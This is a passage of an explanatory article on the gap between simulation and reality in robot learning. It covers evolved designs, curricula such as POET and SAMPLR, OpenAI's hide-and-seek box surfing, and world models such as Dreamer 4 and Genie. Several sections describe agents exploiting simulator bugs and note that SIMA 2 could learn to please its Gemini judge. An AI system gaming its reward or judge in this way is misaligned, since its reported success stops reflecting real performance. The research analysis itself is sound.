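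The errors were systematic, whereas in the simple model they are random. All five overrated wings were longer than 45 centimetres, and none of the other eight was. Rosser and colleagues think that small errors in the individual blades compounded in the longer, more complex wings. A search for lift in this simulator would therefore keep moving towards long wings, however many candidates it tried. The simulator also underrated good designs. The researchers suspect this was because it left out an effect in which a wing gains lift from air disturbed by its previous stroke. The search was still useful, since three of the evolved wings produced more lift than the best hand-designed one.

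Experiments with robot swarms suggest that how much freedom the search has also matters. Neural networks can represent a huge variety of responses to sensor readings, including some that suit only the simulator. In 2014 Gianpiero Francesca and colleagues introduced a more restricted method, in which the search assembles a controller from ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards a light, and tunes their settings. They compared it with evolved neural networks on e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots. The networks did better than the restricted method in simulation but worse on the real robots.

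*Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues, 2023) repeated this kind of comparison with a later version of the modular method and a second robot, the Mercator, about three times the size of an e-puck. The robots had to gather on a black spot, travel back and forth between two kinds of area, or keep visiting every part of a grid. The researchers generated 120 controllers, ten for each combination of method, robot and task, and ran each once in simulation and once on three physical robots. The modular controllers still behaved satisfactorily on both kinds of robot, but the evolved networks typically failed to reproduce what they had done in simulation.

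Kegeleirs and colleagues also moved controllers from one kind of robot to the other within the simulator. The evolved networks outperformed the modular controllers on the robot for which the search had designed both, but did worse on the other robot. Real physics can't explain this reversal, because both tests took place in simulation. The result fits the researchers' explanation that the networks had adapted too closely to one simulated robot. In the simple model, the ready-made behaviours probably reduce how much the errors vary between candidates, which leaves the search less error to select.

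Each swarm had only three robots, and the research group that developed the modular method ran the experiment. The size of the loss also depended on the robot. The evolutionary method was originally meant for e-pucks, but to the researchers' surprise, its networks did better on real Mercators than on real e-pucks.

### Losing a skill and misapplying it

The overrated wings failed by producing too little lift. A robot that falls over or freezes after transfer fails similarly, because it can no longer do what it did in the simulator. A skill can also survive the transfer but produce a result nobody wanted.

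Soft robots have provided examples of both. *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab et al., 2019) describes an earlier silicone robot that changed shape on command, as it had in simulation, but couldn't travel. It was heavy, its feet gripped the floor too well, and all its active parts inflated at once, so it pulsed in place.

The new robots were cubes with eight positions, each of which could hold an inflatable silicone block, a passive one or nothing. The researchers simulated all 6,561 (3⁸) possible designs in under two hours and scored each by how far it travelled from its starting point, regardless of direction. They built 108 designs and tested the movement of nine, three times each. The two designs that travelled furthest in the simulator also travelled furthest in reality, but in the opposite direction from their simulated versions. One simulated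 robot pushed itself along with its inflatable limb, while its physical copy used the limb to pull itself the other way.

Kriegman and colleagues tried many settings for the simulator's friction, and none gave the right direction for all nine robots. Dividing each simulated block into 27 smaller ones didn't help either. They suspect the friction rule itself is wrong. In the simulator, friction depends only on how hard two surfaces press together, but the friction of real soft materials also depends on the contact area and how strongly the surfaces stick.

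A silicone cube three centimetres wide can move the wrong way without hurting anyone, but a larger machine that made a comparable mistake could be dangerous. Suppose a warehouse robot trains among simulated workers who always step aside. It may learn that the quickest route is straight at them. After transfer, it would drive towards a real worker who hadn't seen it coming, even if its motors, sensors and steering all worked as intended. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring a policy that exploits a simulator's errors can endanger people nearby.

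The score may not reveal a failure of this kind. The gap between simulation and reality looked small when Kriegman and colleagues compared the distances their robots travelled, but it was much wider when they compared velocities, which include the direction of travel.

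## What open-ended search adds to the gap

The overrated wings and the backward-moving cubes came from ordinary searches with fixed goals and a fixed environment. An open-ended search runs in the same faulty simulators, but it may also reward agents for unusual behaviour, generate the environments they train in, and train them against one another. Any of these can make an otherwise harmless simulator error matter. They can also make policies more robust, which is largely why researchers use them.

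### Rewards for unusual behaviour

A directed search for a fast gait rewards a simulator error only if the error makes some gait look faster. A novelty search scores each behaviour by its distance from those already found, so it can reward an error that produces any new behaviour. For example, if a simulated foot can sink into the floor and leave the robot vibrating in place, a directed search would discard that robot for going nowhere, but a novelty search would keep it and might breed from it.

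People also tend to check simulators on ordinary behaviour. For example, engineers might compare a simulated robot with the real one at speeds of up to one metre a second, in a simulator that allows three. A search that keeps one gait for every tenth of a metre a second would then keep ten gaits inside the checked range and twenty outside it. If the search sorted gaits by four traits, and the engineers had checked a third of the range of each, they would have covered 1/81 of the combinations, or about 1.2%. Many of the other combinations would be impossible for any gait, but the search would spend most of its effort finding out which ones the simulator permits.

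This argument is based on how novelty rewards work, not on results from physical robots, and one physical result is evidence against it. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis's damaged six-legged robot walked again because an algorithm had thousands of different gaits to choose from. Variety produces more candidates that fail in reality, but it also improves the chance of finding one that works, provided somebody tests them on the robot. The argument also applies less strongly to POET than to pure novelty search, because POET rewards novelty only in its courses.

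Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a benchmark in which a novelty search must find as many different policies as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. A similar rule might keep a search inside the checked range of a simulator, but it would be difficult to follow because the search would have to predict, before running a behaviour, whether it leaves that range.

### Environments that nobody could build

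POET tests its courses for difficulty and novelty but doesn't compare them with any real place, so they can drift away from terrain that a robot might meet. Even a fixed set of features can produce odd terrain. The quadruped benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues adds slopes, stairs, bumps, blocks and trenches together in one height map, with the slopes, stairs and trenches arranged in rings around the robot's starting point. A carpenter could build some of these terrains, but they don't look much like a hillside or a building site.

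Some generated environments are impossible even in the simulator. In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) adapted POET to a two-dimensional game in which the player carries a key to a door while being chased by monsters. Random changes to a level could make it unwinnable, so the researchers added a check. It rejects a level if a player moving at random can win it, or if a planning program given 40 milliseconds per move can't. In two runs without this check, most levels were similar and the system solved a smaller share of them.

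The planning program looks ahead using the game's own rules, so it can only confirm that a level is winnable under those rules. A similar check on a simulated physical task would accept a gap that a walking robot can cross only by exploiting a bug in the simulator's physics. The search would then train robots on that gap and create new courses from it.

Strange training courses would matter little if the resulting skills worked everywhere. In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) tested how well such skills carry over to new terrain. They evolved the leg sizes of POET's two-legged walker together with its controller, and compared POET with two hand-made training schemes. One used only flat ground, and the other rotated each population through five courses (flat ground, pits, rough terrain, stumps and stairs),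 making an obstacle course harder whenever a walker did well enough on it. Each scheme had ten runs of 384,000 trials.

The POET walkers did best on their own courses and on slightly altered copies. With further alterations, they lost points faster than the walkers trained on the hand-made rotation, which were ahead after eight alterations. The rotation walkers also did best on the hardest unfamiliar courses, though they did worst on flat ground. Stensby and colleagues think the frequent changes of course forced a careful, slower gait. Their POET runs were short, and the courses hadn't become very difficult by the end, so a longer search might have given a different result. The experiment also varied only the terrain, not the simulated physics.

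Ecoffet and colleagues point out that transfer is also harder to test because invented courses are costly to build by hand. A policy may therefore go into use without a physical trial on any course like those it trained on.

### Opponents that adapt to the same flaw

When agents train against one another, a simulator error that helps one side also changes what the other side learns. For example, in OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), teams of hiders and seekers played in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders. As the teams competed, they went through six stages of strategy. Early on, the hiders built shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in.

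Later, the seekers began "box surfing," which meant climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Tried to Train AI Agents to Play Hide-And-Seek* (2019) explains that this worked because the simulator let an agent move with a box whether or not the agent was touching the ground. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had not expected this. The hiders responded by locking every box in place before they built their shelter.

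Packt Hub lists other tricks from the same project. Some hiders used the contact physics to get rid of ramps, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When the researchers hadn't added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases grabbed a box and ran away with it indefinitely.

Box surfing is easy to spot, but the hiders' defence against it looks sensible. An engineer who saw only the final hiders would see agents securing loose objects and have no reason to suspect the physics. Those hiders would still spend time locking every box in an arena where boxes can't be surfed, and fixing the simulator after training wouldn't remove the habit. Training agents against each other can therefore spread the effects of one simulator error to agents that never exploit it.

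OpenAI didn't put these agents into robots, so the study shows joint adaptation to a flaw but not a failed transfer to the real world. The researchers did test the agents on other simulated tasks, with mixed results. *Emergent tool use* describes an agent that could place objects precisely when building a shelter but couldn't use that skill elsewhere, even after a small amount of extra training.

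### Unsupervised environment design and regret

Much of the recent work on invented environments is called unsupervised environment design. A designer writes a simulator but leaves some settings open, such as the friction of the floor or the position of the walls. An algorithm then chooses these settings to suit the learner as it improves. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls each complete choice of settings a level, a term that also fits POET's courses.

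Many of these algorithms choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the learner's own:

regret(θ, π) = U_θ(π*) − U_θ(π)

Here θ is the level, U_θ is the expected return on it, π is the learner's policy and π* is the best policy for that level. If the learner averages 90 points on a course and the best policy averages 250, the regret is 160. A search for low scores would keep picking a course with an impassable chasm, but a search for high regret leaves it out if the learner already does as well as any policy could, because the regret is then zero.

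The best policy is usually unknown, so the algorithms estimate regret. PAIRED, a method from 2020, trains a second learner and uses how much more reward it earns than the first as the estimate. Prioritised level replay instead uses the learner's errors in predicting its own future rewards, and replays the levels with the largest errors. Yuan and colleagues object that regret measures what an agent could learn in theory, which leads algorithms to choose levels that are too hard for it at the time. They score a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters, and report better results on simulated mazes and a survival game.

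None of these scores distinguishes a real skill from a simulator exploit. If PAIRED's second learner finds a physics bug that the first one hasn't found, its lead grows, and the level generator gets a higher reward for producing levels where the bug works. The curriculum would then search for places where the simulator is wrong. This is a prediction from the definition of regret, not a reported experimental result.

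The choice of method can also make the levels more realistic. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) compared the racing tracks that different methods produced. PAIRED often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit its second learner. A robust version of prioritised level replay chose the most challenging of many random tracks, and these looked more like circuits people design, such as the Nürburgring.

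Jiang also makes the best case for inventing environments. Agents easily overfit to a fixed set of simulated environments, while the real world keeps producing new ones. Drawing environments at random from a huge space doesn't solve this, because useful ones become rarer as the space grows. An adaptive curriculum can keep finding useful environments, and in Jiang's simulated experiments it made agents more robust on levels they had never seen.

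### When a curriculum teaches the wrong odds

A curriculum can produce a bad policy even if the simulator's physics is perfect, because the curriculum changes how often the policy encounters each condition in training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this change curriculum-induced covariate shift. Their example is a self-driving car on roads that occasionally have ice, which is hard to spot in advance. A curriculum that concentrates on difficult conditions will expose the car to far more ice than it would meet in reality.

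The following invented numbers show why this matters. Driving fast earns 10 points on a dry road and loses 100 on an icy one. Driving slowly always earns 5. If a share p of roads is icy, fast driving earns on average

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

which is better than 5 as long as p is below 1/22, or about 4.5%. If 1% of real roads are icy, the car should drive fast and earn 8.9 points a road. But if half the roads in its curriculum are icy, fast driving loses an average of 45 points there, and the car learns to drive slowly. On real roads it then earns 5 points instead of 8.9.

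A curriculum can also teach the car to take too much risk. Suppose 10% of real roads are icy and the curriculum leaves ice out. The car learns to drive fast because that earns 10 points on every training road. On real roads, driving fast loses an average of 1 point, while driving slowly would earn 5. The car has accidents on the icy roads, whereas an overcautious car wastes time. Even training with ice on 1% of roads would teach the same policy.

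Jiang and colleagues define the problem in terms of everything the agent has seen and done so far, its history τ. The true value of a policy, given that history, is

V_real(π | τ) = Σ_θ P_real(θ | τ) · V(π | τ, θ)

where P_real(θ | τ) is the real probability of the settings θ after that history, and V(π | τ, θ) is the policy's expected return if those settings hold. During training, the curriculum's probabilities take the place of the real ones. The shift is harmful if, for some history, the policy that is best under the curriculum's probabilities is not the best under the real ones.

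The shift does no harm if the history reveals the settings completely and the curriculum includes every setting that can occur in reality. The sum then has only one term left, so it doesn't matter how common the setting was in training. For example, if the car could always see ice ahead, it would learn to slow down for ice and drive fast otherwise, whether the curriculum had 1% ice or 50%. With ice on 1% of real roads, it would earn 9.95 points per road.

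So better sensors can fix the problem, and the danger comes from whatever the agent can't determine before it has to act. For a legged robot, that might be loose gravel under leaves or a plank that may not hold its weight. A shift can also be harmless by luck. If the curriculum has 3% ice and the real world has 1%, fast driving is the better choice in both, because both are below 4.5%.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small game where an agent kicks its way through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and gives a reward of 10, so the banana has the higher average reward, 3.0 against 2.1. A curriculum that controlled both the rooms and the correct fruit kept switching the correct fruit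 to raise the agent's regret, and its agents performed worst. When the curriculum controlled only the rooms and the apple's chance of being correct was fixed at 70%, the agents learned to pick the banana and also solved levels with more rooms.

### Correcting the odds with SAMPLR

Fixing the odds works well in the fruit game because the hidden fact matters only at the very end. On an icy road it would take away the curriculum's main advantage, since the car would rarely get to practise on ice. Jiang and colleagues developed a method called SAMPLR that lets the curriculum choose icy roads while the car learns the real odds. In their driving experiment it works as follows:

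1. The curriculum picks a track that seems useful for learning, often with unrealistic amounts of ice.
2. As the car drives, the program records which stretches had ice. It combines this record with the real distribution of ice to work out how likely ice is on the stretches ahead.
3. A second simulator copies the exact physical state of the first, then redraws the ice on the unvisited stretches using those probabilities.
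4. The program carries out the car's action in the second simulator, and the policy learns from the reward and next state that result.
5. The same results give the track its score, which decides whether the curriculum uses it again.

The first simulator therefore determines which situations the car gets into, and the second determines what the car learns to expect from them. In the experiment, ice was usually rare, but the amount varied from track to track. Before the car started driving, the estimated chance of ice on any stretch was 1 in 16, or about 6%. If the car found ice on five of the first 20 stretches, the estimate for the next would rise to 6 in 36, or about 17%. If it found none, the estimate would fall to 1 in 36, or about 3%.

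Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for these corrected results is also optimal under the real odds, for every history that training includes. The method assumes that the simulator can be reset to any chosen state, which most simulators allow or can easily be made to allow. It also assumes that the designer knows the real distribution of whatever the agent can't observe. Jiang and colleagues say this distribution is often available from data or from the rules of the task, and that a program could estimate it from samples.

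The second assumption is much harder to meet for open-ended search. A road authority may have records of ice, but there are no records of how often a robot will encounter a hidden weak plank on a type of obstacle that POET has just generated. A wrong estimate also recreates the original problem. If the designer assumes 1% ice and the real figure is 10%, SAMPLR will train the car to drive too fast.

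The researchers trained cars on random tracks for 5 million steps and tested them on longer simulated Formula 1 circuits, with ten runs per method. The cars saw the track as an image that didn't show the ice, and they couldn't brake or accelerate on icy stretches. These are the average returns:

| Ice on the test track | Random tracks | Curriculum | Curriculum with real ice odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
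| Real distribution (about 6% on average) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of stretches | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Under the real distribution, SAMPLR did no better than holding the odds fixed. It did better on tracks with far more ice than usual, and the advantage was statistically significant at 40% ice and above.

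The uncorrected curriculum did worst in every row. It had trained its cars on less ice than the random tracks did, so the reason differs from the one in the original example. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the curriculum selected dry tracks more often because they allow higher scores, which leaves more room for regret. A designer who expected regret to produce an overcautious car would have been wrong. The direction of the shift depends on how the curriculum scores levels, so designers have to measure that direction.

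The second simulator in this experiment was a perfect copy of the environment, with the correct distribution of ice. The results therefore show how SAMPLR performs when both of its assumptions hold exactly.

### Fourteen curricula on simulated quadrupeds

The benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues is broader and uses robots with more realistic bodies. It includes simulated versions of the Unitree Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, a robot from Wrocław University of Science and Technology. The policies had no view of the terrain ahead, and a trial succeeded if the robot covered a set distance without falling.

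The researchers tested each policy on two main kinds of terrain. The familiar kind came from the same generator as the training terrains, with every feature shrunk to a quarter size. The held-out kind consisted of seven types of regular terrain that no curriculum had used, such as staircases, waves and evenly spaced trenches. Some of it went beyond the training range. Before scaling for the size of the robot, the trenches were up to 20 centimetres wide, while the training gaps were at most 6.

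No curriculum was best in every comparison. Legged-robot engineers commonly use one that moves robots up or down through rows of increasingly difficult terrain according to how well they walk. It was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of 20 comparisons, more than any other curriculum. ACCEL, which, like POET, starts with easy terrains and keeps altering the useful ones, met that standard in 11 comparisons. Drawing terrains at random from the full range met it in none.

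| Robot | Best curriculum on familiar terrain | Same curriculum on held-out terrain | Best curriculum on held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL with growing obstacles, 91.2% | 59.0% | The same |
| Go1 | ACCEL scored by learning progress, 64.0% | 40.4% | Terrain rows, 45.8% |
| Go2 | Terrain rows, 34.1% | 27.7% | ACCEL, 33.4% |
| Barkour | Terrain rows, 60.1% | 42.8% | Replay of terrains solved about half the time, 45.2% |
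| Spot | PAIRED with mutual imitation, 17.9% | 23.2% | The same |

The rates aren't comparable between robots. The commands include turns, so even a simulated Spot that followed them perfectly would cover the required distance only about 62% of the time, compared with 95% for Barkour.

On three of the five robots, the leader on familiar terrain was not the leader on held-out terrain. Some of the leads are small, which weakens this finding. On Go1 and Go2, the familiar-terrain leader was significantly worse than the winner on held-out terrain, but on Barkour the terrain rows were not.

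Some of the other differences are larger. On Barkour, training on random, very easy terrain did almost as well as the terrain rows on familiar terrain, with 59.5% against 60.1%, but on held-out terrain it reached only 28.3%, against 42.8%. The replay method that scored highest on held-out terrain had solved only 31.1% of the familiar terrains. Someone who chose a Barkour curriculum by its score on familiar terrain would have missed both the weakness of the easy-terrain training and the strength of the replay method.

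All of these tests ran in the same family of physics simulators as the training. They measure how policies cope with unfamiliar ground, but not with wrong friction, slow motors or noisy sensors. A curriculum that does well on held-out terrain might still rely on a physics error that the training and held-out terrains share.

### Evidence from physical robots

None of the walker, racing, quadruped or hide-and-seek experiments included a physical robot. They measured or observed the effects of unfamiliar terrain, wrong odds and joint adaptation to a physics flaw in simulators, but they don't show how large those effects are after transfer. So far, only reasoning supports the claims that novelty rewards add to the gap and that regret does so by leading a curriculum towards exploits.

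Policies trained with adaptive curricula have worked on real machines, so an adaptive curriculum doesn't prevent transfer. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues transferred a policy trained with the original terrain-row curriculum to ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Ecoffet and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2019 robot hand, which learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube through automatic domain randomisation, a method that widens the simulator's range of settings as the policy improves. To measure what an adaptive curriculum adds to the gap, someone would have to train two sets of policies in the same simulator, one with the open-ended part and one without, and run both on the same robot.

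## Training inside learned world models

POET, hide-and-seek and the quadruped benchmark all run in hand-written simulators, so each can generate only the kinds of environment its programmers provided for. POET, for example, can widen a gap but can't fill it with water. Adding more options only delays the problem. DeepMind's AdA agent trained in a successor to XLand with 25 billion possible task variants. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the flow of new abilities still began to level off after about a month, and attributes this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

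A world model is a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings. The kind that has attracted the most attention since 2024 works on video. It predicts the next image from the recent images and the agent's next action, without calculating forces or collisions. Each predicted image then becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

Such a network can learn from video of almost anything, so a search could generate a new environment from a text description, without anyone having to program it. In 2019 Jeff Clune suggested that a universal world model could give open-ended search a space containing every type of environment. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is an attempt at one. It turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames a second, and the user can type in changes along the way, such as different weather or an extra person (Parker-Holder and Fruchter,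 2025, *Genie 3*). Parker-Holder and Fruchter expect world models to offer agents an "unlimited curriculum" of environments.

### From recordings to a policy

Training a policy in a world model takes four stages:

1. Record what a robot or a human player sees and does.
2. Train a network on the recordings to predict the next observation from the action.
3. Let the agent practise in the network's predictions, usually with a second network supplying the reward.
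4. Run the resulting policy in the real environment.

Dreamer 4, another DeepMind system, went through all four with Minecraft as its real environment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) started with 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The agent did not interact with the actual game until they tested it.

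A network has to extrapolate to events that its training recordings leave out. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists failures and recoveries among the things that robot datasets still rarely contain. A network trained on very few examples of dropped cups may predict that cups stay in the gripper. Hafner and colleagues guarded against a similar bias in a game. Half of the sequences they used showed players accomplishing one of the tasks, which was useful for teaching the agent to act. But a network trained to predict the game from those sequences would predict success too often, so they trained its predictions only on the other half, which they drew evenly from all the recordings.

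Recorded actions were less of a constraint. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model gained 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. Ordinary web video, which comes without actions, is therefore a possible source of training data. But both measures compare images, and an image can be nearly right even if it shows the gripper a centimetre out of place.

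A learned world model makes errors that a hand-written simulator wouldn't. In a physics engine, a cup exists until code deletes it. A video model keeps no list of objects and generates each new frame from recent ones, which in Dreamer 4 cover the last 9.6 seconds. A chest that has been out of view for longer may be changed or missing when it should reappear. Even visible items in the player's inventory sometimes turn into other items.

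Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to attempt 16 tasks inside several models of Minecraft. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model. In Oasis, building tasks failed because the model added large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

Small errors also build up, because each predicted image feeds into the next. If a model has a 2% chance at each step of losing an object that matters to the task, it will have lost the object in 18% of its rollouts (sequences of predictions) after 10 steps and in 87% after 100. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the earlier images it works from, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in its own output.

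Learned world models can mispredict physical contact, as hand-written simulators do. *WoVR* (2026), which describes a method for training robot policies in a video model, includes a case where the model shows a gripper grasping an object, but the real gripper fails to grasp it with the same actions.

In the third stage, that false grasp can earn a reward, because the reward network usually receives only the predicted images, and these look like success. The world model may also learn to predict success simply because the agent has been given the task. Players who set out to mine diamonds find them more often than other players, so a network that received the task as input might predict a diamond regardless of what the agent did. Hafner and colleagues prevent this by withholding the task from the part of the network that predicts the world.

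In the fourth stage, the finished agent played 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A pretrained vision-language model that was then trained only to copy the players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the world model therefore taught Dreamer 4 skills that worked in the game. But Minecraft is itself a program with simple, blocky physics, so the result is little evidence that such practice would work for tasks involving friction or flexible materials.

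Hafner and colleagues also trained their model on recordings of a robot. People could then steer the robot in the model's predictions as it flipped a bowl or moved a towel, and the researchers judged the predicted physics accurate. This tested the model's predictions but did not test a policy on a physical robot.

### SIMA 2 in Genie's worlds

The closest work so far to open-ended search in a learned simulator combines the simulator Genie 3 with SIMA 2, an agent that acts in virtual worlds using a keyboard and mouse (SIMA Team, 2025). SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's language model. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts.

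In Genie 3, the team let SIMA 2 practise a set of tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and also on most of the test tasks, which took place in natural scenes it hadn't trained in. The team calls this a "preliminary working example" of an agent learning inside a universal world model.

The natural scenes were new to the agent, but they came from the same world model as the urban ones. If Genie 3 simulates collisions incorrectly, it probably does so in forests as well as streets, and this test wouldn't reveal the error. The scores share a weakness too, since the agent could learn what the Gemini judge rates highly.

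ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 hadn't seen before, gave the team a better check. SIMA 2 again practised on tasks from Gemini and learned from Gemini's scores, but what worked depended on the game's own rules. When a person gave it instructions, the improved agent got much further through the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour. ASKA is a hand-written simulator, so this result is evidence for the training method but not for the accuracy of Genie 3. The team leaves physical robots for future work.

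Accounts differ on how long Genie 3's worlds stay consistent. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that they stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model can recall details from up to a minute earlier. TechSpot later put consistency at around a minute. Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, and The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* gives its limit as two minutes, double that of Genie 3. The doubling must refer to the one-minute figure.

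In Genie 4, a language model checks the images as they appear and plans what should happen next. Drift remains a problem. According to the Israeli news report *כמו במטריקס, רק באמת* from ynet, DeepMind acknowledges that objects can lose their permanence in long or heavily edited simulations.

Two minutes is long enough to practise picking up a cup or crossing a room, but an experienced player needs 20 minutes to find a diamond in Minecraft, and any household task in which the robot has to remember where it put something also takes much longer. Genie 3 also limits agents to a small range of actions and simulates several independent agents in one scene poorly. An open-ended search like hide-and-seek, in which teams invent uses for boxes and ramps, would need a wider range of actions and several agents acting independently.

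DeepMind has begun to connect Genie 4 to robotics. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so engineers could rehearse a scenario before trying it for real. One demonstration was a humanoid robot playing checkers. Neither news report gives a result from the physical robot.

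### Results on physical robots

Researchers have obtained results on real robots by training policies in world models built for particular robots and tasks. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Researchers first train them to copy demonstrations, then have them practise in the world model.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports success rates on a real robot before and after this practice, along with those of π0.5, the strongest of the rival policies it tested:

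| Task | Copying only | After practice with the world model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Duck | 95.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into place) | 23.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% |
| Cup | 33.3% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | 43.4% | 75.1% | 61.4% |

An improvement of almost 32 percentage points is hard to explain if the world model's errors dominated what the policy learned. The robot still failed one attempt in four, and on Push-T, where success depends on friction and repeated contact, it failed about half the time. A person also chose all four tasks, and the experiment did not test the world model's ability to generate new environments, which is what makes it attractive for open-ended search.

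*WoVR* also reports higher success rates on several kinds of real robot. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that practice in a world model trained on recordings of a robot playing with objects by itself made real movements smoother and more accurate. But it also reports that when practice went on too long, some policies kept improving in the model while their success rate on the real robot fell.

### Why practice drifts towards the model's mistakes

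The decline in *PlayWorld* is an example of the selection for error that affects any search in a faulty simulator, but a learned simulator makes the problem worse because its predictions are most reliable in situations that resemble its recordings. At first the policy copies those recordings, so it stays where the model is accurate. To do better than the demonstrators, it has to try things they didn't do, where the model has less data. Some of the model's predictions there will be too favourable, and training reinforces the actions that lead to them, so the policy spends more of its practice in the situations the model overrates.

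Open-ended search would go beyond the recorded data sooner, because it deliberately looks for new behaviour. Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended if its output keeps surprising an observer but becomes more predictable as the observer sees more of it. Random flicker in a video model fails this test because it stops being novel once the observer has learned how often each kind of flicker occurs. A door that disappears every time the agent turns its back would pass at first, because the glitch is new and follows a rule, so a search built on that definition could treat it as a discovery.

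Researchers usually try to limit the drift by keeping rollouts short, starting each one from a real recorded situation and ending it before many errors can build up. In the example of the lost object, stopping at 10 steps instead of 100 cuts the share of spoiled rollouts from 87% to 18%. Dreamer 4 starts its rollouts from recorded situations and uses another network to estimate the reward that would follow after a rollout ends. This network also learns from the model's predictions, so its estimates reintroduce some of the error.

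Dreamer 4 also penalises the policy for straying too far from how people played. The penalty keeps the policy closer to the recorded play but limits its ability to find new strategies.

Fresh real data can correct the world model's errors. If a policy relies on a grasp that works only in the model, running the policy on the robot records the failure, and the model can learn from it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the previous Dreamer, which learned this way. Every agent found diamonds within 100 million steps of real Minecraft. At the game's 20 updates a second, that many steps would take about 58 days. A game can run faster or in many copies, but the same training on hardware would take one robot all that time or require many robots, which brings back the time and expense that made simulation necessary.

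### Penalising uncertainty

Where fresh data is expensive, a system can at least avoid relying on predictions that look doubtful. A common way to find them is to train several models on the same recordings, an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. The policy then trains on a reduced reward:

r_pen(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r is the average reward that the models predict for action a in situation s, u is their disagreement, and λ is the weight on that disagreement. Tianhe Yu and colleagues popularised penalties of this kind in 2020 with MOPO, which uses the models' estimates of their uncertainty as u.

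Suppose a robot can lift a cup by its body or by its rim. Three models predict the chance of success in percent, which serves as the reward. Disagreement is the highest prediction minus the lowest, and λ is 0.5.

| Grip | Three predictions | Average | Disagreement | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 68, 70, 72 | 70 | 4 | 68 |
| Rim | 95, 90, 55 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

The penalty makes the robot choose the body instead of the rim, and any λ above about 0.28 would have the same effect. This prevents a mistake if the rim grip really works only half the time, but if the grip works 90% of the time, the robot has rejected its best option.

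Now suppose that every cup in the recordings was dry, and the robot has to lift wet ones. On a wet cup, the rim grip succeeds only 20% of the time, while the body grip still succeeds 70% of the time. All three models learned from the same dry cups:

| Grip | Three predictions | Average | Disagreement | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 68, 70, 72 | 70 | 4 | 68 |
| Rim | 89, 90, 91 | 90 | 2 | 89 |

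The robot chooses the rim and usually drops the cup. Increasing the penalty on disagreement, λ, widens the rim's lead because the models agree more about the rim than about the body, which is the better grip. With λ at 5, the rim scores 80 and the body 50. Disagreement can reveal where the models had too little data, but not where the data led them all to the same wrong answer. Testing the grip on a real wet cup would quickly reveal the error.

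Ensembles also require a lot of compute when each member is a large video model. Training Dreamer 4 alone took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a single world model and trains a separate network to score how likely each rollout's images are to be false, given the robot's actions. The policy's training takes this score into account. The scoring network can detect an impossible grasp without a second world model for comparison, provided it has learned to recognise that kind of error.

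Any such penalty on uncertainty also discourages the novelty that open-ended search is meant to find, because the models are least certain about unfamiliar behaviour. Some exploration methods instead reward an agent for going where the models disagree, because data from there improves the models most. This is a sensible way to choose the next real experiment, but if no real experiment follows, it steers the policy towards the models' least reliable predictions.

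### Whether the gap has narrowed or moved

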